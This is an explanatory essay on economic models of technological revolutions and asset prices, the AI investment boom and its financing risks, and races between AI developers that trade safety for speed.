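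In the 1840s it was far from obvious that railroads would be widely adopted. Canals and rivers still carried most American freight, and they were much cheaper. By the end of the 1850s there was little doubt. The rail network had grown from 9,021 miles in 1850 to 30,626 in 1860, and in 1856 builders completed the first railroad bridge over the Mississippi. Pástor and Veronesi place large-scale adoption around 1857.

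Railroad beta rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856, then dropped to about 1.0 just after 1857. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railroad share prices fell by 58.3 percent, compared with 33.9 percent for other shares. The price-dividend ratio of railroad shares fell from 24.9 in 1846 to 6.5 in 1857, while the ratio for other shares fell from 14.0 to 9.1.

The data are thin because no month before 1848 has usable returns for more than five railroad shares, and each estimate of beta uses only 36 months of data. Both price indexes also trended downwards over the whole period, so the records are better evidence of a fall than of a boom.

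The United States banking panic of 1857 is a simpler explanation for at least part of the fall. Pástor and Veronesi point out that share prices were already dropping and interest rates rising several months before the panic began in October. They add that the gap between yields on risky and safe company bonds was unusually wide from 1857 to 1859, which suggests that investors were demanding more compensation for risk. That fits their model, but investors also demand more compensation for risk in an ordinary financial crisis.

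For the internet, Pástor and Veronesi treated the Nasdaq as the new sector and the NYSE and Amex together as the old one. They shortened the simulated revolution to six years because the internet spread quickly.

| | Simulated six-year revolution | Actual American data |
|---|---|---|
| Beta of the new sector | rises from 0.7 to 1.65 | rises from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002 |
| Volatility of the new sector | rises to over 65% a year | rises from 11% in 1995 to 47% in early 2002 |
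| Volatility of the old sector | doubles to 38% a year | rises from 8% in 1995 to 21% in late 2002 |
| Market-to-book ratio of the new sector | falls by 4.5 in 2.7 years | falls by 5.3 in 2.7 years |
| Market value of the new sector | rises fivefold, then falls by half | rises fourfold, then falls by three-quarters |

The match is close, especially for beta. The last row gives an index of Nasdaq share prices. But Pástor and Veronesi had no independent date for when the internet was adopted. They inferred that adoption was complete by October 2002 largely because prices reached their lowest point then and beta and volatility peaked at about the same time. Volatility tends to be high at the bottom of any crash, so its peak adds little evidence for that date.

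Productivity is a more independent check. In the model, it starts to rise immediately after adoption, and a three-year average of American productivity growth did rise from 1 percent a year in 2002 to 2.5 percent in 2004 and 2005. However, Ben Bernanke, in a speech that Pástor and Veronesi quote, dated the first acceleration in output per worker to around 1995, which makes it harder to treat 2002 as the year the economy switched.

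Studies of individual firms and industries support the theory's claims about risk. Pástor and Veronesi cite work by Sreedhar Bharath and Siva Viswanathan on 252 traditional firms that launched commercial websites. For firms that launched them before March 2000, the increase in risk was mainly idiosyncratic, while systematic risk increased for those that launched later. Pástor and Veronesi also cite Gerard Hoberg and Gordon Phillips, who found that betas rose after industry booms between 1972 and 2004. The evidence was strong only in competitive industries, so it may apply less to AI if a few large developers dominate the market.

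### What changes if people can choose when to adopt

An economy doesn't normally decide whether to adopt a technology on a date everyone knows in advance, so Pástor and Veronesi solved a second version of the model in which people can adopt at any time. In their plot, the market-to-book ratio still rose and fell, and they concluded that the timing made no important difference.

Gutierrez and Ready ran the same model with Pástor and Veronesi's public code and also plotted share prices. With a fixed decision date, prices rose and then fell. When people could choose the date, the ratio again fell in the later years, but prices kept rising until adoption.

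A firm's market-to-book ratio can fall while its market value rises if its book value grows faster. A firm with a book value of $10 million and a ratio of 4 is worth $40 million. If its book value is $15 million three years later and its ratio is 3, it is worth $45 million. In the model, a technology reaches the threshold only after a long run of exceptional profits. Firms reinvest these profits, so their book value grows quickly. Investors know that such profits will probably return towards normal. The ratio falls as this happens, but shareholders lose nothing because they expected the decline.

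To explain why the fixed date matters so much, Gutierrez and Ready compare two extreme prices. One is the price of a share in the new sector if the economy will never adopt the technology, and the other is the price if it adopts immediately. The second is lower because of systematic risk. They show that the actual price is close to a weighted average of the two:

log M ≈ w log M(never) + (1 − w) log M(now)

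Here w is the fraction of the remaining time that people expect to pass before adoption. Good news about the technology raises both extreme prices but lowers w. The share price falls only if the news brings the expected adoption date so far forward that the extra risk outweighs the extra profits.

Such jumps are possible because the decision date is fixed. In Gutierrez and Ready's model, which runs for 30 years from the technology's appearance, the economy either adopts the technology in year 8 or never does. This calculation treats never adopting as adopting in year 30. Shortly before the year 8 decision, a little good news could raise the chance of adoption from 10 to 90 percent, which would move the expected adoption date from year 27.8 to year 10.2. In the main calibration, the approximation implies that this change alone would cut the share price by about three-quarters.

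If people can adopt whenever they like, an estimate just below the threshold means they will probably adopt a little later. The threshold also tends to fall over time, because people have less to gain from waiting as they learn more. If it falls by 1 point a year and the estimate otherwise stays the same, raising the estimate by 1 point brings adoption forward by one year, whether the estimate started 2 or 10 points below the threshold. By the same approximation, adopting one year sooner lowers the price by about 8 percent in year 8, but the higher expected profits raise it by about 21 percent, so the price still rises on good news.

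Systematic risk still lowers share prices in this version, but gradually. Part of the effect is present from the beginning, so the shares start out cheaper than they would with a fixed date.

Gutierrez and Ready tried sixteen combinations of assumptions about risk aversion, conversion costs, the noise in the new sector's results and how quickly productivity returns to its average. Prices rose and fell in every case with a fixed date, but in none with free timing. To produce a fall with free timing, Gutierrez and Ready had to raise risk aversion from 4 to 10 and cut the half-life of productivity shocks from about two years to six months. Even then, prices fell only for technologies at least four standard deviations better than people had first expected, or about one technology in 30,000.

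This is a strong objection because it is based on the original model and code. Pástor and Veronesi had suggested that prices might behave similarly if firms with different conversion costs adopted one after another, but they didn't work this case out. Gutierrez and Ready's reasoning suggests that gradual adoption would instead spread out the increase in risk and prevent a crash.

Some real cases may resemble a fixed date, such as a regulator's ruling on whether anyone may use a technology. News can also come in larger steps than either version of the model allows. A single convincing demonstration might bring expected adoption forward by ten years overnight, although it would presumably raise expected profits too.

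### Profits during the dot-com crash and the AI boom

If rising systematic risk causes a crash, share prices should fall while expected profits are still improving. Gutierrez and Ready looked for this pattern in the dot-com years by tracking the 20% of Nasdaq firms with the highest price-to-sales ratios at the end of 1996. They measured both actual earnings and analysts' forecasts for the coming year, relative to book value. Profitability fell as prices collapsed, and before mid-2002 it had fallen much further than at firms on the older exchanges.

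In an earlier study of the Nasdaq, Pástor and Veronesi attributed the crash mainly to bad news about profits. Their 2009 paper emphasises the discount rate instead. Both may have contributed, but a large fall in profits leaves less of the crash for the discount rate to explain.

A defender of the 2009 model could reply that profits are a poor measure of a technology's productivity, because competition may have destroyed internet firms' profits just as the internet was making the rest of the economy more productive. That is plausible, but falling profits would then explain falling prices without systematic risk. The doubling of the Nasdaq's beta is harder to explain by profits alone. Gutierrez and Ready did not run a formal statistical test or estimate how much each cause contributed, so the discount rate may still have made the crash worse.

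Gutierrez and Ready also examined the shares held by five large AI investment funds from October 2022 to December 2025. Prices and profitability rose together. They argue that widespread adoption of AI was by then likely but not certain, citing a survey in which about 70 percent of firms were using AI. They reason that good news should already have begun to lower prices if the 2009 mechanism were at work.

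This evidence is weaker than their theoretical argument, as they partly acknowledge, because nobody can precisely measure the probability of economy-wide adoption. Many firms can use AI without depending on it, so the 70 percent figure doesn't show how close the economy was to large-scale adoption. The data also end before the fall in AI-related shares that *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (Krugman, 2026) described in late November 2026. That fall would support the 2009 model only if expected profits from AI kept improving while prices dropped.

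### What remains of the 2009 model

Pástor and Veronesi do not appear to have published a reply. Much of their theory holds despite the objection, including the shift from idiosyncratic to systematic risk, which occurs whether or not the adoption date is fixed.

There is direct evidence of this shift for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2023) used about 535 million employee résumés, along with job advertisements, to measure American firms' employment of workers with AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, betas rose at firms that increased their share of these workers. Firm-specific volatility fell, though the fall was not always statistically significant, and total share volatility hardly changed. Spending on robotics, other information technology and research had no similar effect on beta.

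The increase was small. A firm's beta rose by 0.05 more if its share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more than average. If investors require 5 percent a year more from shares than from safe bonds, this would add a quarter of a percentage point to the firm's discount rate. The effect was about twice as strong on days when the market did well as on days when it did badly, and investors worry less about shares that move with a rising market. Babina and colleagues studied firms throughout the economy, and their data end before the current boom, so the effect on AI developers today could be larger.

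According to a column in Advisor Perspectives, the model's simplest lesson is that the valuation ratios of AI-linked shares, such as price to earnings, will fall as the economic importance of AI becomes clearer. This happens in both versions of the model. But a falling ratio doesn't make it harder for a company to raise money if its share price is still going up.

The claim that a technology's success is enough to make prices crash is now hard to defend. In the 2009 model, a crash in AI shares could be a sign that AI was about to transform the economy. If Gutierrez and Ready are right, the more likely causes are bad news about profits or earlier overpricing, and both would make investors less willing to fund AI developers.

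The model can't show how much less they would invest, or how much a boom adds to investment, because it assumes the new sector uses negligible capital. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge that it therefore fails to predict the heavy spending that often accompanies a technological revolution. They give the example of the optical fibre that companies laid in the 1990s. Billions of dollars' worth of it was still unused when they published the paper.

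## Models of the AI investment boom

AI companies, unlike the firms in Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model, need enormous amounts of capital. Three papers from 2026 offer different explanations of why they are spending so much. Ricardo Caballero, in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that high share prices can fund investment that later justifies part of the boom. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate how much more productive AI must have become for companies' spending plans to make sense. *The AI investment race*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the spending as a contest in which companies invest too much.

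### How high prices can build real capital

Caballero's model depends on Tobin's q, the market value of existing capital divided by its replacement cost. If a data centre costs $1 billion to build and investors value an identical one at $1.3 billion, q is 1.3, and building another is profitable. Tobin's q resembles the market-to-book ratio but uses today's replacement cost instead of the value recorded in the accounts.

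In the model, capital grows each year at the rate

ψ log q − δ

where δ is the fraction of capital that wears out and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to prices. With the illustrative values in Caballero's appendix (ψ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05), capital stays constant when q is about 1.13. It grows by 5.5 percent a year when q is 1.3 and by 11 percent when q is 1.5.

Investment booms normally slow down because, as firms add machines, there are fewer people to work with each one, so an extra machine earns less. AI capital weakens this effect because it can do workers' tasks. Firms can add machines and AI together, and over a certain range the return on capital doesn't fall.

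AI also changes who receives income. Wages for the tasks that AI takes over become profits for the owners of AI capital. Workers in the model spend everything they earn, while owners save more as they get richer. This extra saving lowers the long-run interest rate to ρ/(1 + θW), where W is the owners' wealth, ρ is their impatience and θ is how much they value wealth for its own sake. The lower rate makes a larger stock of capital worth keeping.

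The economy is in a steady state when capital earns just enough to cover wear and interest. There are three such states, and with Caballero's illustrative values they work out as follows:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital stock (model units) | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.51 |
| AI's role | none | partial | as large as data, computing power and organisation allow |
| Yearly earnings per 100 units of capital | 9.1 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
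| Interest rate | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Workers' share of income | 66.7% | 65.0% | 62.3% |

If capital rises from the low state to 1.20, every 100 units earn 8.90 a year, but owners need 9.03 to cover wear and interest, so they let the stock shrink again. If capital rises to 1.40 instead, 100 units still earn 8.90, but owners need only 8.73 because their greater wealth has lowered the interest rate. They keep investing until AI reaches its limits and the economy settles in the high state. The middle state is the tipping point between these two outcomes.

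Tobin's q is the same in all three states. The high state has more capital, but its share prices are no higher relative to the cost of that capital. Any boom in q must therefore end, even if it moves the economy to the high state. Wages are about 3 percent higher there than in the low state, although workers receive a smaller share of total income.

### Can optimism justify itself?

In Caballero's February draft, *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), fully rational investors can start the economy's move from the low state to the high one. If they all expect the economy to get there, share prices jump and companies invest. The resulting growth and lower interest rates then justify the prices.

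By the same reasoning, a crash can be self-fulfilling. If investors come to expect partway through the boom that the economy will return to the low state, prices fall and companies invest so little that capital wears out faster than they replace it. The economy then returns to the low state as investors expected, even if nothing about AI has changed.

This version works only if expanding capital is moderately costly. If expansion is very cheap, companies build so fast that q never rises far above its normal level. If it is very costly, only implausibly high prices would produce enough investment. Caballero described the paper as "a possibility argument" and said he didn't mean that current prices and investment fully fit a model of rational investors.

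The June version of Caballero's paper drops the claim that rational optimism is enough to move an economy from the low state to the high state. Rational investors will pay a high price for capital today only if the economy can deliver good returns in every later year. In the revised model, rational prices can lead to the high state only after capital has passed the tipping point, so an economy in the low state needs investors to overvalue capital for a while to get there.

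In the revised model, investors overestimate the return on capital, and disappointing results gradually correct them. If they start by overestimating it by x₀, the overestimate after t years is x₀/(1 + ht), where h is how quickly they learn. With h = 0.1 the overestimate takes ten years to halve, and with h = 0.5 it takes two. The boom leaves a lasting benefit only if companies build enough capital before the overestimate fades, so a small overestimate that fades slowly may do more good than a large one that fades quickly.

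If the boom succeeds, prices drift down and the capital remains. If it fails, prices crash and the economy returns to the low state. Investors can lose money in both cases because they paid for returns they didn't receive.

There is no direct evidence that the real economy has three steady states. If owners don't save more as they get richer (θ = 0), the model generally has only one. Caballero says that his figures are illustrations, not estimates. The paper's two versions, less than four months apart, use different saving rules and parameter values, and they reach different conclusions about whether rational investors can start the boom. So the result seems to depend on details that nobody has measured.

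The model also assumes that 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Wachter and Wachter use 25 percent for AI capital, because chips and servers last about four years. At that rate, much of what companies build during the boom would need replacing before investors lost their optimism.

BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) simulates a different danger, a "demand bottleneck" in which AI moves income away from workers who would have spent it on goods and services. Companies then expect fewer customers and stop investing in further automation. In Caballero's model, the same shift in income keeps investment going. In two other BIS scenarios, AI raises growth permanently and the long-run interest rate rises, whereas Caballero's model requires that rate to fall.

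### The productivity gain that would justify the spending

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, use companies' investment spending to infer how productive those companies expect their capital to be. To do this, they assume that companies invest until the last dollar just earns its required return.

Wachter and Wachter estimate the stock of AI capital from the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022. They assume that this was just enough to replace the quarter of AI capital that wore out that year, so the whole stock was worth $620 billion (155/0.25). They expect the five companies to invest a total of $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, which includes company forecasts and Wachter and Wachter's own estimate for 2027.

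In the model, if AI becomes 2.69 times as productive, companies want 2.69 times as much capital. Raising their capital stock from $620 billion to about $1,670 billion costs roughly $1,050 billion. Replacing worn-out equipment costs another $155 billion in the first year and about $1,250 billion over the next three. Together these costs match the planned spending, so a 2.69-fold productivity gain would justify it. With a smaller gain, the companies would lose money on the investment.

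In a call published by The Capitol Forum, Jessica Wachter described the companies as "playing catch up" with a productivity boom that had essentially already happened. On her account, they are building in response to real productivity gains, not high share prices.

Since nobody knows whether more breakthroughs will follow, Wachter and Wachter give 2029 and 2030 an even chance each of bringing another gain of the same size. This produces three scenarios:

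| | No further breakthrough | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | moderate | transformative | singularity |
| Probability | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Addition to the size of the economy by 2030 | 5% | 20% | 58% |
| AI sector's share of output | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| Yearly AI investment afterwards | $441 billion | $1,186 billion | $3,192 billion |

Even the moderate scenario is optimistic by some standards. Wachter and Wachter contrast it with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percent over ten years.

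In the moderate scenario, AI is as useful as companies had believed, but yearly investment still falls from an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027 to $441 billion, because the companies have built the capacity they lacked and need only replace what wears out. Chip makers would face a severe slump even though their customers' original investment had paid off.

The mere chance of another breakthrough can also leave companies with too much equipment. In the version of the model without building delays, an even chance of a breakthrough raises the capital companies want from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion. If neither breakthrough comes, they later want only $1,763 billion, so about 40 percent of the larger stock is surplus. The companies made no mistake, because it was reasonable to prepare for a breakthrough.

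### What share prices imply about later breakthroughs

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to infer the yearly chance of a breakthrough after 2030. The large American companies in the S&P 500 index paid dividends of 1.06 percent of their share prices in May 2026. If investors require a return of about 8 percent after inflation, the constant-growth formula implies that dividends must grow by about 7 percent a year. A breakthrough that multiplies AI productivity by 2.69 adds 169 percent to it, so average growth of 7 percent requires a yearly probability of 0.07/1.69, or about 4 percent. At that rate, the chance of no breakthrough in twenty years is 44 percent.

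This estimate is much weaker than the 2.7 estimate because it attributes the expected growth of the whole market to AI breakthroughs and assumes that share prices are right. It also depends on the required return, which includes an equity premium of 5 percent. With a premium of 3 percent, the same calculation gives a yearly probability of about 2.7 percent. American companies also return a lot of cash through share buybacks. Counting that cash would lower the growth required in total payouts, and therefore the estimated probability.

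Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the figure of 2.7 measures managers' beliefs, which may be wrong. If so, they write, the current spending would be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". They also note that companies may over-invest because each hopes to win a market that can't support them all. Even when each company's spending is treated separately, the implied productivity gain still ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. But this doesn't rule out a race, because a company that expects to take customers from its rivals will build more than its own technology justifies.

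### A small contest

Two firms are competing for a market worth $100 billion. Each firm's share of the market equals its share of total spending, so a firm that spends x when total spending is X makes a profit of

100x/X − x

in billions of dollars. If both firms spend $5 billion, each takes half the market and makes $45 billion. But a firm that raises its spending to $15 billion takes three-quarters of the market and makes $60 billion, so its rival has to respond. They stop at $25 billion each. From there, a firm that spent $30 billion would see its profit slip from $25 billion to $24.5 billion, and one that spent $20 billion would make $24.4 billion.

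With four firms, each spends $18.75 billion, less than before, but their total spending rises from $50 billion to $75 billion. Their combined profit falls from $50 billion to $25 billion.

In this example, spending only divides up a fixed market. Real data centres also let companies serve more customers, so suppose instead that total revenue is 20√X billion dollars, still divided in proportion to spending. Revenue then grows with spending, but more and more slowly.

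| $ billion | One joint plan | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 100 | 225 | 306 |
| Total revenue | 200 | 300 | 350 |
| Total profit | 100 | 75 | 44 |
| Total profit if revenue is a quarter lower | 50 | 0 | −44 |

If the firms could agree on a joint plan, they would stop at $100 billion, where another dollar of spending brings in only another dollar of revenue. But at that point, one of two equal firms would bring in $1.50 by spending another dollar, because it would gain a dollar of new revenue and take 50 cents from its rival. Both firms therefore keep spending, and together they invest 2.25 times as much as they would under the joint plan. Four firms invest about three times as much.

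*The AI investment race* models a richer contest, in which firms compete for a few dominant positions, and bases its numbers on company accounts and disclosed deals. It estimates investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level under conservative assumptions and about three times where demand is less elastic. Customers then buy little more when prices fall, so extra capacity mostly moves revenue between firms. In the small example, overinvestment is also lower when demand is more elastic. If total revenue grows with X to the power of 0.8 instead of the square root of X, the ratios drop to 1.8 for two firms and 2.4 for four.

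The joint plan is efficient only for the firms. Competition also makes AI cheaper, and customers may gain a great deal that developers can't charge for. If those gains are large enough, the best level of investment for society could be close to what the race produces, or above it. The BIS working paper measures over-investment against the technology's social returns, so its estimates depend on how well it values these gains. They also depend on whether a few winners will take most of the market.

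The BIS result can be roughly combined with Wachter and Wachter's calculation. If the planned $2,452 billion is 1.5 times what companies would spend without a race, the productivity gain needed to justify the no-race spending is 1.9 instead of 2.7. If it is three times as much, the required gain is about 1.2. So the same planned spending could reflect a large technological improvement or a modest one that many companies are competing for.

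### Why a race makes a bust likelier and deeper

Over-investment leaves firms with little margin if revenue falls short. In the table, if revenue is a quarter lower than expected, a joint plan still makes a good profit, two firms only break even, and four lose a combined $44 billion. *The AI investment race* likewise concludes that larger booms end in deeper busts, and that only a strong gain in productivity can sustain the current boom.

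Early commitment makes a bust more likely. Suppose the market in the example is equally likely to be a quarter larger or a quarter smaller than expected. If it turns out smaller, firms that waited to find out would invest less, and even four competing firms would make a combined profit of about $25 billion. If they had invested before knowing, they would lose $44 billion. But a firm that waits may lose its place to one that doesn't, so all of them may choose to invest early.

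A firm that makes a loss may fail if it has borrowed heavily. Each of the four firms has spent $76.6 billion, and in the smaller market each takes in $65.6 billion. If shareholders provided all the money, they lose $11 billion and the firm can carry on. If the firm borrowed $70 billion, it can't repay the loan in full, even before interest, and may have to sell its equipment.

AI hardware is specialised, so a company forced to sell it will mostly find buyers among other AI companies, which are probably short of money at the same time. *The AI investment race* cites a 1992 paper by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny that makes this argument about industries in general. Forced sales push down the price of used chips, including those that other companies have pledged as security for loans. Lenders may then demand repayment from companies that had been coping. These losses are larger when companies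 have borrowed more.

Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, expected AI companies to rely more on debt because their investment needs were outgrowing the cash they earned. They judged the risks to the financial system moderate, but noted that share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets. Shareholders may still be rational, since uncertainty about growth can raise share prices, while lenders get back no more than they are owed.

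Circular financing adds to the danger. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that rents its computers, the developer can commit to more computing power than its own customers could pay for. The cloud company gains a stake in the developer and a large customer, and this demand leads it to borrow to build more data centres.

If the developer fails, the cloud company loses both its stake and its customer. Suppose the cloud company's assets exceed its debts by $15 billion. It could survive losing the $10 billion stake alone, but if the data centres it built for the developer also lose $8 billion in value, its debts will exceed its assets, and its own lenders and suppliers may take losses too. This is contagion, in which one firm's failure weakens the firms connected to it. *The AI investment race* finds that failures spread more easily when the connections are concentrated in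 a few firms. A cloud company with fifty small customers could lose one without much trouble.

Circular deals make some risks much harder for investors to diversify away. If someone owns shares in the developer, the cloud company and its chip supplier, all three investments may depend on the same customers. A developer can't default on its shareholders, so one that sells a stake may survive a bad year that would have ruined it if it had borrowed the same money, although its backer still bears the loss.

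According to Fortune (2026), the BIS annual report warned that disappointing returns could "turn the capex boom into a protracted investment bust". Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) also reported the BIS's concern that a fall in American share prices could reduce wealth worldwide, because American shares make up so much of the global market.

### Do valuations cause the race or reflect it?

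The three models predict different outcomes if AI share prices fell sharply without any news about the technology. In Caballero's model, investment would fall because prices drive it. With his illustrative values, a drop in q from 1.5 to 1.13 would stop an 11 percent yearly expansion. The model can explain how high prices finance a build-out, but because it has no rival firms, it can't explain why one developer would feel pressed to overtake another.

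In Wachter and Wachter's model, companies can always raise money at the return investors require, so a fall in share prices matters only if that return rises. Even then, an increase in the required return on AI capital from 15 to 20 percent a year would reduce the amount companies want by only about 16 percent, because the equipment wears out quickly and its owners get their profits soon. Shares could fall much further because they depend on more distant profits. Valuations in this model mostly reflect the boom, and Wachter and Wachter use them as evidence about the future.

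In the BIS contest, rivalry drives the spending, which would continue as long as companies still wanted the prize and could pay for the race. Share prices can intensify the race by making the prize look larger. In the fixed-market example, firms that think the market is worth twice as much spend twice as much. High share prices may also make it easier to borrow or arrange circular deals. A fall in share prices would slow the companies that depend on outside money, while those with plenty of cash could carry on.

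A bust that removes one competitor may lead the others to spend more. If one of the four firms in the growing-market example runs out of money, each of the three survivors spends $93 billion instead of $77 billion, because it has a better chance of winning each customer. Total spending still drops, from $306 billion to $278 billion.

None of the papers tests which way the causation runs. All three mechanisms could operate together, with a real improvement in AI starting the boom, rivalry enlarging it and high share prices helping less wealthy companies keep up. The best evidence would come from a fall in share prices unrelated to AI's prospects, such as one caused by higher interest rates. If developers that rely on new funding cut back while cash-rich rivals did not, valuations would be helping to cause the race. If all of them kept building, the technology or the rivalry itself would more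 likely be the cause.

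## Models of speed against safety

Developers that race to build may also save time by skipping precautions. The best-known formal model of this idea is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first advanced AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. As Polborn explains in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), only one team succeeds in this model, and its precautions alone determine the risk of a catastrophe. The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable their rivals are, because teams that discover they are close give up more safety. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that this knowledge increases the danger only if a small lead is likely to decide who wins.

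### Dividing money between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds a limit on firms' resources to the race. Firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of being first. Resources put into safety delay AGI but lower the chance that it leads to "doom", an existential catastrophe.

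The firm that wins the race expects an enormous reward if all goes well. A catastrophe caused by any firm hurts all of them, so a firm can't protect itself by staying out of the race.

In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves money from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, each firm expects to lose rather than gain from the arrival of AGI, but they all race anyway. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect the firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

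A simplified example with the same ingredients shows how this can happen. (It is not Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' own model, and its numbers are invented.) The prize V and the loss from a catastrophe C are both worth 100 to each firm. The risk of catastrophe, p, is half the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed, so a firm that spent everything on speed would face a 50 percent risk. When all firms behave alike, the race is worth

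U = [s(1 − p)V − SpC]/(r + S)

to each of them. Here s is one firm's yearly chance of reaching AGI, S is the combined chance for all firms, and r is the discount rate, set at 5 percent. A firm gains only if it wins safely, but it loses if anybody causes a catastrophe.

A firm that spent everything on speed would have a yearly chance of 10 percent with normal funding and 40 percent with four times as much. The table shows the outcome when no firm can do better by changing its own split between speed and safety.

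| Firms | Funding per firm | Risk that AGI is catastrophic | Average wait for AGI | Value of the race to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | 18.3% | 27 years | 26.8 |
| 1 | fourfold | 12.5% | 10 years | 50.0 |
| 2 | normal | 22.4% | 11 years | 10.6 |
| 2 | fourfold | 21.0% | 3.0 years | 16.1 |
| 3 | normal | 25.0% | 6.7 years | 0 |
| 3 | fourfold | 25.0% | 1.7 years | 0 |
| 6 | normal | 28.7% | 2.9 years | −14.6 |
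| 6 | fourfold | 29.2% | 0.7 years | −16.8 |

The critical number of firms is three. Each then has a 25 percent chance of winning safely (a third of 75 percent) and a 25 percent chance of suffering a catastrophe. Since the prize and the loss are equally large, each firm's expected payoff is zero.

With six normally funded firms, each expects to lose 14.6. All of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one firm left the race while the other five carried on as before, it would expect to lose 24.4, because it would still face the risk of catastrophe and could no longer win the prize.

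The example also reproduces the effect of dividing a fixed pool of funding among more firms. One firm with twice the normal funding spends 31 percent of it on speed, and the risk is 15 percent. Two firms sharing the same money spend 45 percent on speed, and the risk is 22 percent. Four firms sharing it spend 53 percent on speed, and the risk is 26 percent.

In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss from a catastrophe appears in every firm's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so a worse catastrophe does not deter firms. In the example above, by contrast, each firm controls how safe its own AGI would be, and doubling the loss from a catastrophe lowers the risk with two normally funded firms from 22 to 16 percent.

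### Why extra money can help or hurt

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, but more dangerous if it is above.

Part of the reason is that a better-funded firm can afford more work on both safety and new capabilities. According to UChicago Harris, additional resources may let firms do this when there are few of them. But this doesn't explain why the effect reverses at exactly the point where racing stops being worthwhile.

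The example suggests a reason. Winning ends the race, so a firm that wins today gives up whatever the continuing race was worth to it. In the example, a firm is content with its split between speed and safety when

V − 2p(V + C) = U

The left side is the value of a little more speed at the moment of winning, minus the loss from the extra danger. The right side is what the firm gives up when the race ends.

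With two firms, each expects to gain from the race. Extra money makes that gain come sooner, so the race becomes more valuable. Each firm then has less reason to take risks to finish early, and it moves some resources to safety. With six firms, each expects to lose, and extra money makes that loss come sooner. Each firm becomes more eager to win before another firm ends the race, so it moves resources to speed. With three firms, the expected value of the race is zero at either level of funding, so the split between speed and safety doesn't change.

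Setting U to zero gives a critical number of 2 + V/C. This is three when the prize and the loss are equal, and four when the prize is twice as large as the loss. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad as the prize is good, the critical number falls to just over two. If firms see extinction as far worse than losing the race, even three competitors could exceed the critical number.

The reversal in the example relies on the assumption that danger depends on the share of resources a firm devotes to speed. If danger depended instead on the absolute amount spent on safety, extra money could lower the risk even above the critical number. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for AI.

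Near-term risk can also rise while the risk per arrival falls. With two firms, quadrupling funding lowers the risk per arrival from 22.4 to 21.0 percent, but it raises the chance of a catastrophe within five years from 8 to 17 percent, because AGI is much more likely to arrive by then. This matters if governments or outside researchers could make AGI safer given more time.

### When two rivals are worse than ten

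Polborn's earlier model, from 2025, leads to a different conclusion about the number of firms. Each firm chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but a catastrophe follows if any firm passes an unknown danger point. Otherwise, the firms compete for a prize, and those with more powerful technology are more likely to win.

The risk depends only on how careful the least careful firm is. A firm that is more careful than its rivals weakens its own technology without making anyone safer, so it does better by loosening its restrictions to match theirs. In every equilibrium without random choices, all firms are equally careless, even if some care much less about winning. How careful they can be depends only on the firm that values winning most.

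A given level of restriction can last only if

α(N − 1)π/[N(N + π)] ≤ ε

The left side measures competitive pressure. N is the number of firms, π is the ratio of the keenest firm's prize to its loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how decisive a technological advantage is. On the right, ε is the percentage fall in the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when firms loosen their restrictions by 1 percent.

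The parameter α measures how decisive a technological advantage is. A firm whose technology is 10 percent more powerful than its only rival's has a 52 percent chance of winning if α is 1 and a 72 percent chance if α is 10. Polborn shows that when α is high enough, firms abandon all restraint even if the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe.

If α is 1 and the prize is worth a tenth of the loss, the pressure is 0.024 with two firms, 0.018 with four and 0.009 with ten. It is highest with two because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many firms, while each firm would still suffer the full loss from a catastrophe. But if the prize is worth ten times the loss, the pressure is 0.42 with two firms, 0.54 with four and 0.45 with ten. By this formula, the pressure is highest with two firms only when the prize is worth less than the loss.

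In both models, a single firm is safer than two, but the kind of competition differs. In the 2026 model, the first firm to reach AGI wins, and each additional rival makes it more likely that somebody will reach it soon, whatever the others do. In the 2025 model, every firm has a product and they compete to make the most powerful one. Frontier developers compete in both ways, so economic theory alone doesn't settle whether a sixth developer makes the others more reckless.

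### Releasing early or waiting to learn

A developer with a finished model still has to decide when to release it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can release a possibly unsafe technology now or test it for one period first. Release reveals whether the technology is safe, while testing may miss a danger. A firm that releases early keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives if its technology proves safe, perhaps because it has gathered useful data or customers dislike switching.

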